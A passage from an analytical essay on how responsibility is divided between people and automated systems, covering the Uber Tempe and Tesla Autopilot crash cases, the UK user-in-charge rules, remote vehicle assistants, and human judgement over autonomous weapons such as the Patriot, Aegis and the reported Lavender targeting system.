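The first is to let such systems work with full autonomy and stop demanding a human in the loop. No operator would then be blamed for the machine's decisions. But someone would still have to choose the system's settings, monitor its results and answer for them, as the engineer does in the brake factory. Victims would also need a way to get compensation when a system harmed them without being defective.

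The second is to *limit automation* so that people keep a larger share in the outcome. This may be justified where people have a right to a human decision, or where a machine cannot respond to the morally relevant facts. It can also reduce accuracy, for example if the factory bought a worse module to raise the inspector's share. A regulator who accepted that loss would need to justify the human role on grounds other than accuracy.

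The third is to keep making the machines more capable while keeping a human in the loop. Douer and Meyer warn that organisations may then include people only to satisfy regulations, though those people have no real effect. They also expect some people to lose motivation and others to interfere too much, either of which would probably make the whole system perform worse.

A human in the loop could still be worthwhile for rare emergencies, even if the human's average causal share is small. The organisation would have to show that the person can recognise such an emergency and has the time, practice and authority to stop the system. If it cannot, it should not hold that person accountable for failing to stop the system.

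## Drivers and safety operators of automated vehicles

A driver can usually take back control of an automated car by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal, but this only helps if the driver notices the problem in time to act. Being able to take control makes it easy to hold the driver responsible for whatever the car does, including things the driver had no chance to prevent.

### What the driver keeps at each level

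SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Three of them matter most here:

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road constantly and correct the car when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving under certain conditions | Be ready to take over when the car asks |
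| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits, and stops safely by itself if it cannot continue | Nothing, as long as the car stays within those limits |

At Level 2, the driver has the same duty as in an ordinary car but much less to do, so attention can drift, as Bainbridge feared in automated plants. A Level 3 driver may look away, so the driver's influence depends on how much warning the car gives. A Level 4 passenger has no driving duty and may have no controls. Any human influence then comes from the engineers who set the car's limits and the staff who assist it remotely.

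The levels describe what a system is designed to do, and a test operator may have a heavier duty than the level suggests. In 2018, Uber was testing cars in Arizona that drove themselves on routes it had already mapped. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, classifies the car in the crash described below as Level 3. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, considered the system Level 4 in intent. But the software was unfinished, so Uber required the person in the driver's seat to watch the road throughout, as a Level 2 driver must, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

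### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo SUV, killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety operator. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

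| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies it as an unknown object that is not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies it as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
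| 1.5 | Classifies it as unknown and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a bicycle is in the car's path, but suppresses braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in time, but the software could not predict her path because it discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's training prepared operators for them.

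Once the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its programmed limits. It could not, so it planned a gradual slowdown instead.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have stopped the car at about the point where it hit Herzberg. If the car had braked within the software's limits on force and suddenness, it would still have hit her at over 30 mph.

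The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but an independent test with a crash dummy also found that the standard car would avoid the collision or slow down considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

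#### What the operator could have done

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The streetlights were bright enough and nothing blocked the view. Vasquez looked down for about five seconds, which used up that time.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. A car travelling at 45 mph covers about 200 feet in that time. One takeover is not enough to establish how quickly drivers usually respond, but with a three-second response, an alert could not have replaced watching the road. If the software had warned her as soon as it recognised the emergency, and she had again needed three seconds, the car would have hit Herzberg before she took control. Even Volvo's system would have warned her only 2.5 seconds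 before impact.

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the place where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a reliable system less carefully. It cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. It had also found inattention and overreliance among the causes of crashes in Level 2 cars in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. Since finishing her training, Vasquez had completed the Tempe route 73 times with the car driving itself. But complacency does not fully explain her conduct, since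 a television programme was playing on her phone throughout the trip, according to streaming records.

#### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, identified Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras could have revealed phone use, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's inadequate oversight of testing.

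Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not explain why in her letter. She returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the operator would or should have seen.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging application on another phone, not watching the programme. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only",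 which was to watch the road.

Vasquez barely affected the car's movements in the 19 minutes before the crash, so her causal share over that period was close to zero. She was still at fault because she had a clear view, enough time and full authority to take over. Her fault does not excuse Uber, which relied on an operator it seldom checked and disabled a braking system that might have saved Herzberg. Vasquez fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only in part, because she could have prevented the crash. The stronger complaint is that she alone faced prosecution, although Uber's decisions also contributed to the crash.

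### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to divide responsibility more explicitly in a case about Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and injured Angulo.

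Benavides's estate sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) combined the two cases. The plaintiffs claimed that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Fortune (2025) reported that McGee, who admitted he had been distracted, settled separately.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the compensatory awards before this split were $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo.

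| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59.0 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200.0 million | $200.0 million |
| Total | $329.0 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla has to pay only 33 per cent of the compensatory damages, whereas under joint and several liability it might also have had to cover McGee's share. The split does not reduce the punitive damages, which are meant to punish Tesla and make up more than four fifths of what it owes.

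In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the car was not defective, that the company had given extensive warnings and that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. According to CarComplaints.com's report, *Benavides v. Tesla*, it also argued that he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. Tesla also argued that the jury should not have heard about Elon Musk's statements or about other accidents that it considered dissimilar.

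The percentages could affect the punitive damages too. In its motion, Tesla argued that Florida law limits these to three times the compensatory damages awarded against it, which would be about $128 million. The same limit applied to the plaintiffs' full compensatory award would be $387 million, well above the $200 million the jury awarded.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments for setting it aside. Tesla has asked a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect (Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). In September 2026, the plaintiffs answered that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects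 led to the crash (Curley (2026), *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* supports Tesla. The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026, so neither the split of responsibility nor the damages award is final.

### Why 67 per cent is not a human share

The jury judged fault in one crash, after hearing evidence about Tesla's warnings, Musk's statements and other accidents, whereas Douer and Meyer's share is an average over many cases. The verdict is therefore not a human share of 0.67 in their sense.

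Suppose a Level 2 car and its driver meet 1,000 situations in which either might brake. The car's software brakes in 100 of them, and the driver cancels five of these by pressing the accelerator. In the other 900, the driver brakes ten times. The calculation used for the factory inspector gives the driver a share of about 22 per cent.

If the driver had been looking for a phone on one of those ten occasions and had not braked, the share would fall only to about 21 per cent. But that occasion could be a fatal crash, and a jury could put most of the fault for it on the driver. The other 999 situations would barely affect the jury's decision.

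Warnings and advertising can also change the percentages of fault a jury assigns without changing the driver's causal share. One manufacturer might state clearly that the driver must watch the road, while another implies that the car can drive itself. If drivers behaved identically in both cars, their causal share would be the same, but a jury could reasonably put more fault on the second manufacturer. The jury in *Benavides* judged Tesla's conduct, including how it designed and described Autopilot, whereas Douer and Meyer's formula compares the driver only with the machine's outputs.

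The jury's percentages also had to add up to 100, whereas under Chockler and Halpern's measure, McGee and the car's braking system could each score 1. Whether both would score 1 depends partly on how his foot on the accelerator affected the car's ability to brake.

A causal share could still be useful evidence in such a case. If a manufacturer's records showed that drivers almost never corrected the car, even when it made serious mistakes, the manufacturer would have reason to expect drivers to be inattentive. That could support a claim that the company should have monitored them better.

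### Drivers who misuse the system

The argument for shifting blame to the manufacturer is much weaker if the driver understands the system and deliberately misuses it. Suppose a Level 2 car warns its driver to watch the road and sounds an alarm when the driver's hands leave the wheel. The driver attaches a weight to the wheel to silence the alarm, then watches a film. The car fails to brake for a pedestrian whom any attentive driver would have seen. In this case, the driver had clear warnings, enough time and full power to intervene.

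This driver's causal share might be zero, but only because the driver disabled the safeguard meant to keep people involved. The driver can justifiably be blamed for both the missed braking and the earlier choice to put others at risk. The manufacturer might still bear some fault if it knew the trick was common and could easily have prevented it, but it could not fairly be blamed for misleading this driver.

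Some drivers make matters worse by taking control. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Model 3 that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. The driver was controlling the car's speed at that point, but the pedal data alone is not enough to establish whether the driver meant to accelerate or pressed the wrong pedal.

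American courts have not assumed that a driver-assistance system excuses the driver or that it is defective. In 2022, California prosecutors charged a driver with vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla, on Autopilot, ran a red light in December 2019 and killed two people. It was believed to be the first felony case against a driver using such a system, according to NHPR. The following year, a California jury sided with Tesla in the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot (Fortune, 2023). The verdict in *Benavides* therefore does not establish a standard percentage of fault for other crashes.

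### The UK's user-in-charge

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines in advance when a person in the driver's seat stops being answerable for the driving. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, that person is a *user-in-charge*, meaning someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not doing so. A user-in-charge generally commits no offence if the car drives illegally.

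| Situation | Is the user-in-charge immune? |
|---|---|
| The car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself | Generally yes |
| The car has asked the user to take over, and the time allowed has run out | Generally no |
| The user takes over, but an offence results from what the car did earlier | Yes, if the user then meets the standard of a careful and competent driver |
| The user tampered with the car so that it would drive itself where it was not authorised to | No |
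| The user is unfit or unqualified to drive | No, because the immunity covers only the way the car is driven |

The request to take over is a *transition demand*, and the time allowed is the *transition period*. These rules suit a Level 3 car because they require the person to act only after a warning and some time to respond. If the car breaches certain authorisation requirements after the transition period ends, the user can still be immune. In a prosecution, the person claiming immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, normally, that the transition period had not ended, so the case could depend on a reliable record of when the car issued its demand.

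The Act separates a person's role from what the person caused. It treats the user-in-charge as the driver for other legal duties, but specifies that this does not mean the user caused everything the car did. A user can therefore have a driver's duties without being guilty of the car's errors.

The immunity applies only to a feature that the authorities have approved as self-driving, so a Level 2 driver remains responsible even if the system usually steers well. Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have qualified for it, because Vasquez was supervising an unfinished test system and McGee was using one that required a driver's constant attention.

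These rules do not yet protect anyone. The law firm CMS reports that the government expects to implement the Act fully, including vehicle authorisation, in the second half of 2027. A consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on 9 September 2026. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence on the detailed rules, includes chapters on transition demands and on licensing operators of driverless vehicles.

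Regulations restricting marketing terms for automated vehicles will take effect sooner, on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. They appear intended to stop companies from presenting driver assistance as self-driving, which bears on the dispute in *Benavides* about what McGee had reason to believe. The regulations would apply before a crash, whereas the Florida jury could only assign fault afterwards.

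### Driverless taxis and remote assistants

A driverless taxi has nobody on board with a duty to monitor it. The UK Act calls this a vehicle with no user-in-charge. The law firm SHMA explains that such a vehicle will need two responsible organisations: the *authorised self-driving entity*, such as the manufacturer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator, which oversees it in use. The passenger has no driving role, so a rule that automatically blamed the person in the car would make no sense.

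In the United States, states traditionally regulate drivers and vehicle use, so the rules for driverless taxis vary by state. Police cannot ticket an absent driver, so California passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024. From July 2026, it allows officers to send the manufacturer a notice when an autonomous vehicle appears to break a traffic law. It also requires vehicles with no human operator on board to have a voice link that emergency workers can use to reach a remote operator.

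Remote staff can do two different jobs. A *remote driver* steers and brakes from a distance, and so performs much the same functions as a driver in the car. A *remote assistant* gives the car information or advice while it continues to drive itself. If roadworks block a lane, for example, an assistant might approve a request from the car to cross a solid line to get past, but may have no way to brake if a cyclist appears a second later.

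A company could call both remote drivers and remote assistants "human oversight", but they should not be held responsible for the same things. A remote driver who ignores a visible pedestrian has failed at a task they could perform. A remote assistant who approves a route from a frozen or incomplete picture may have much the same excuse as the weapon operator who sees only labels.

A remote assistant's average causal share over all the car's actions will usually be tiny, because the car rarely asks for help. To judge one bad approval, an investigator would need to know what the assistant saw, how long the connection delayed it, and whether the assistant could have withheld approval or stopped the car. In Tempe, investigators could establish where the operator was looking because Uber had put a camera in the car. They would need a similar record of a remote assistant's screen and responses.

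## Operators and commanders of autonomous weapons

An officer who approves strikes from a screen has much the same job as a remote assistant, but for a system meant to use lethal force. Douer and Meyer had such systems in mind when they built their measure. In their example, a module classifies each object as a target or a non-target, and an operator decides whether to attack. Attacking a non-target may kill civilians or friendly troops, or only waste ammunition. The operator and the module observe different properties of the object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature.

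### Why both loops give the same share

The only difference between an operator in the loop and an operator on the loop is that the first must act to allow an attack on a flagged object, while the second must act to prevent one.

| Module's label | Operator's decision | Action needed in the loop | Action needed on the loop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Attack | Authorise | None | Attack |
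| Target | Hold fire | None | Abort | No attack |
| Non-target | Attack | Order an attack | Order an attack | Attack |
| Non-target | Hold fire | None | None | No attack |

The result always matches the operator's decision. The human share depends only on how often each result follows each label, so an operator who decides the same way in both arrangements has the same share in both. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between the two arrangements "is not always as substantial as commonly perceived".

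They add that this neglects time. The table holds only if the operator always decides and acts in time. When the operator is too late, the two arrangements fail in opposite ways, because a weapon with the operator in the loop does not fire, while one with the operator on the loop does.

To calculate how much this matters, suppose the operator and the module are equally good, each with a d' of 2, and 200 of every 1,000 objects are targets. The operator is rational and has the payoffs from Douer and Meyer's example. Whether the operator decides in time is random and does not depend on the object.

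| Decisions in time | Arrangement | Targets attacked | Non-targets attacked | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Either | 162 | 35 | 55% |
| Half | In the loop | 81 | 18 | 72% |
| Half | On the loop | 150 | 45 | 34% |
| None | In the loop | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| None | On the loop | 139 | 54 | 0% |

With no time to act, an operator on the loop cannot intervene, and the weapon attacks whatever the module flags. An operator in the loop with no time prevents every attack without judging any of them, because the weapon needs approval to attack. The 72 per cent share is also misleading, because the formula counts chance delays in approval as part of the human's contribution.

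If a missile is seconds away, a weapon that waits for permission may not protect anyone, so armies have a reason to put air-defence operators on the loop. But the same shortage of time makes the operator's veto least useful. Douer and Meyer leave decision time to future work and suggest adding to the model the rate at which a person can process information. Longo describes the same problem in disaster response, where people supervising drone swarms may remain formally responsible but lose the practical ability to interrupt the system.

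### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar to track and classify aircraft and missiles. It can fire automatically or wait for an operator. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait fired at a British Tornado that was returning to base, after the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April, another unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

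The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no answer, probably because its transponder had failed. They could have held fire, and the inquiry thought waiting would probably have prevented the loss, since the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on recognising threats and included little on false alarms.

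The crew's trust was reasonable for the war they had trained for. A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, there were nine missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had identified all nine missiles correctly and mistaken only one flight in 4,500 for a missile, about half of its missile warnings would have been false. An operator who knew only that the software was rarely wrong about an aircraft would have trusted those warnings far too much.

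Much of the responsibility for the Tornado's loss therefore lies with people who were not at the console, including those who wrote criteria for anti-radiation missiles so broad that a descending Tornado could meet them, and those who decided what the crew would practise. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which cut it off from the wider air picture. With that second source of information, the crew might have had reason to wait.

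### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards them and had identified itself as an F-14 fighter. He decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

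The Navy's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. One operator had probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had not moved the area he was interrogating as the airliner flew on. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, had tracked the airliner and judged it not to be a threat.

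Douer and Meyer's measure of the human share does not apply to a single event, but the human contribution to this one was plainly large. The mistaken beliefs came from the crew and contradicted what the machine had recorded. A captain who had seen only the recorded altitude and code would have had strong reasons to hold fire. A rule that measured control by the size of the human contribution would rate this decision as highly controlled.

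The design of the equipment still mattered, because correct data is of limited use if people under fire cannot take it in. The large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from small numerical screens and work out from successive readings whether the aircraft was climbing. Investigators recommended changing this.

### Target selection in Gaza

The dispute over Israel's use of AI in Gaza concerns the selection of targets in large numbers. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call described a system called Lavender, based on accounts by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, despite knowing that about 10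 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong.

*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, cites the same review time and error rate as evidence that human judgement can become a rubber stamp when AI generates many targets. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. With a 10 per cent error rate, about 3,700 people would be wrongly marked, and checking a target's sex would reveal few of those mistakes.

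The Israeli military denied this account. It told *The Guardian* that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It said its rules require analysts to examine independently whether each target meets the definitions in international law.

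In both accounts, a person reviews the software's output before a strike, but the accounts imply very different human shares of responsibility. If analysts examined each case independently, they could have rejected many names for good reasons. If they checked only a target's sex, the list largely determined whom the military attacked. Neither side has released records that would settle the matter. An investigator would need to know how long each review took, what other evidence the analyst opened and how many names analysts rejected. A written rule requiring independent examination establishes the analysts' duty, but not whether they had time to perform it.

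### What current policies require

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to leave room for commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 text also requires anyone who authorises or operates these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Operators must be able to understand the interface, and the weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions.

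The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. American delegates told the UN expert group in 2018 that humans can instead exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive's earlier version did not require a special senior review for supervised autonomous weapons used in local defence or fully autonomous ones that applied non-lethal force, and officials could approve others. Douer and Meyer overstate the restriction when they describe that version as confining the weapons to those uses.

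According to the Lieber Institute, the United States regards the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible. A system that defends a base against drones may need less human input than a loitering munition circling over a city in search of a target. At the UN talks in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argues that existing law requires judgement where it matters, and that fixed standards would put forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them.

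The British government's 2022 policy on defence AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Such involvement can mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand. The government has said it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. Since its policy allows control through limits set in advance, that statement does not rule out a weapon that selects its own targets within those limits.

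The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a draft from the treaty's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), contains the most detailed wording on the human role. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to ensure it. Under the draft, a human must assess the legal obligations. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. States should also provide understandable interfaces and training, and take measures against automation bias.

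| Text | Core requirement | What people must do beyond being present | Does someone have to approve each strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Use the weapon with care and keep it within the intended time and area | No |
| UK policy, 2022 | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Supervise the weapon or set its limits beforehand | No |
| UN draft, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Assess the law, limit the attack and understand the weapon | No |

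The UN draft comes closest to addressing the reasons a human's influence may be small, since it covers information, training and the scale of the task. It is weaker on time, because it requires weapons that people can deactivate "in a timely manner" but allows a self-destruct mechanism instead. A weapon could therefore meet this requirement even if nobody could stop it from attacking the wrong object. None of the three texts specifies a minimum time for an operator to review a target.

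#### The talks at the end of 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. The British delegation welcomed the report without saying what control should involve.

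Just before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated its interpretation for the record. It said the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript of the session. States can therefore agree on the report's wording and still disagree about whether a person must be watching when the weapon fires.

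The treaty's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before the conference. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", and that most countries wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them.

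The definition of an autonomous weapon will matter as much as the wording on control. The December draft covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. In September, the chair stressed that the test is what a system can do, not what its designers intended. The definition would therefore cover a weapon with an approval button if the weapon could also fire without approval. It would not cover software that only recommends targets, even if the person who approves them spends 20 seconds on each.

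### Who decides what the weapon may attack

If nobody approves each strike, the important human decisions come earlier. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. That person may still know what kinds of object it will attack, in what area and for how long. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says that during the 2025 talks, the chair asked states whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target.

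How much the person decides depends on how specific the instructions are. The chair's explanation of the September text distinguishes a particular group of targets that the planners have identified themselves, such as one formation of vehicles, from a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. Officers who specify a group have judged the vehicles the weapon will attack, while those who specify a class have judged only a description and must rely on the module to apply it correctly to objects they have never seen.

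Someone also has to choose how many mistakes to accept. In Douer and Meyer's example, a mistake about a target counts one and a half times as much as a mistake about a non-target. With that weighting, if the module with a d' of 2 attacks everything it flags, it attacks 139 of the 200 targets in every 1,000 objects, along with 54 non-targets. If a commander instead decides that a mistake about a non-target is ten times as serious as a mistake about a target, and engineers adjust the criterion to match, the module attacks about 40 targets and two non-targets.

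That one decision spares about 52 non-targets in every 1,000 objects but causes the weapon to miss about 99 targets. An operator who watches the weapon would rarely have as much effect. Yet the commander, like the engineer in the brake factory, has a share of zero by Douer and Meyer's formula. According to the Lieber Institute, the reported rules in Gaza allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking militant. If that is correct, whoever approved that limit influenced far more strikes than any one reviewer.

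### Command responsibility

Under the law of war's doctrine of *command responsibility*, a military superior can be criminally responsible for crimes by subordinates. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires that the commander had effective control over the forces and knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit crimes. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or to have the culprits investigated.

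The doctrine of command responsibility applies to a commander whose staff approve unlawful strikes without proper checks, if the staff's conduct is a crime and the commander should have known about it. The doctrine fits poorly if the only mistake is the weapon's. Unlike a human subordinate, a weapon cannot commit a crime, because it has no intentions and cannot be punished. If the operator also acted in good faith, there may be no crime for which the commander could be responsible.

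A commander can still be responsible for the decision to use the weapon. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. This duty covers the people who choose targets, areas and tolerances, even if they never see what the weapon hits. An officer who deliberately sends a weapon against civilians commits a war crime, just as one who orders a soldier to shoot them does.

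Error rates make the commander's state of mind harder to judge. A commander who knows that one identification in ten is wrong can be practically certain that a long campaign will kill people by mistake, but does not know which strikes will do so. Lawyers disagree about when accepting such a risk becomes a crime. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, but under other rules some courts and commentators accept recklessness for certain crimes against civilians. A breach of the duty to verify a target is unlawful but not automatically a crime.

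Command responsibility does not usually cover programmers, because they do not command the forces that use the weapon. A programmer who knowingly helped someone commit a war crime could be an accomplice, but careless design would rarely meet that test. The state has a wider responsibility and may owe compensation for violations by its armed forces even if no court convicts an individual. States sometimes pay without accepting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

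These limits explain part of the dispute in Geneva. In a Reuters interview carried by ThePrint, in den Bosch said that some states want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps, since the law of war places duties on states and individuals, not machines. The United States answers that commanders, operators and those who approve a weapon already remain accountable. They do keep their duties, but a court still has to connect a particular death to someone's unlawful decision, which is difficult if nobody recorded who chose the criteria or what that person knew about the error rate.

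### Human judgement with a small causal share

Dignity may be one reason to keep human judgement in a weapon system even if it seldom changes the result. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, argued in 2013 that leaving the decision to kill to machines removes a moment of deliberation. On this view, someone should consider the life at stake before ending it. An officer who considered every case seriously would meet this demand even if they always agreed with an excellent module and their causal share was therefore zero. A reviewer who refused one target in five at random would affect outcomes without considering the lives at stake.

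The dignity argument proves less about autonomous weapons than it first seems to, because artillery crews also kill people they have never seen or considered individually. Its defenders can answer that an officer did consider that particular bombardment. On that view, using an autonomous weapon might be compatible with dignity if the target is a specific formation, but not if it is anyone who fits a description. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) draws a partly similar line. It proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature.

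Judging whether an attack is lawful involves more than classifying the target. A tank is a lawful target, but attacking it may still be unlawful if the attack would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage. Douer and Meyer's weapon only classifies objects as targets or non-targets. An officer who almost never disagrees with the classification may still have to judge the surroundings, the timing and the choice of weapon. Some of these judgements depend on the purpose of the attack, about which the module may have no information.

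Human restraint may also matter most in very rare cases. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. That decision would barely change an average taken over his whole career. But one success does not show how often people would make the right choice, and the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft.

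#### The case for better classifiers

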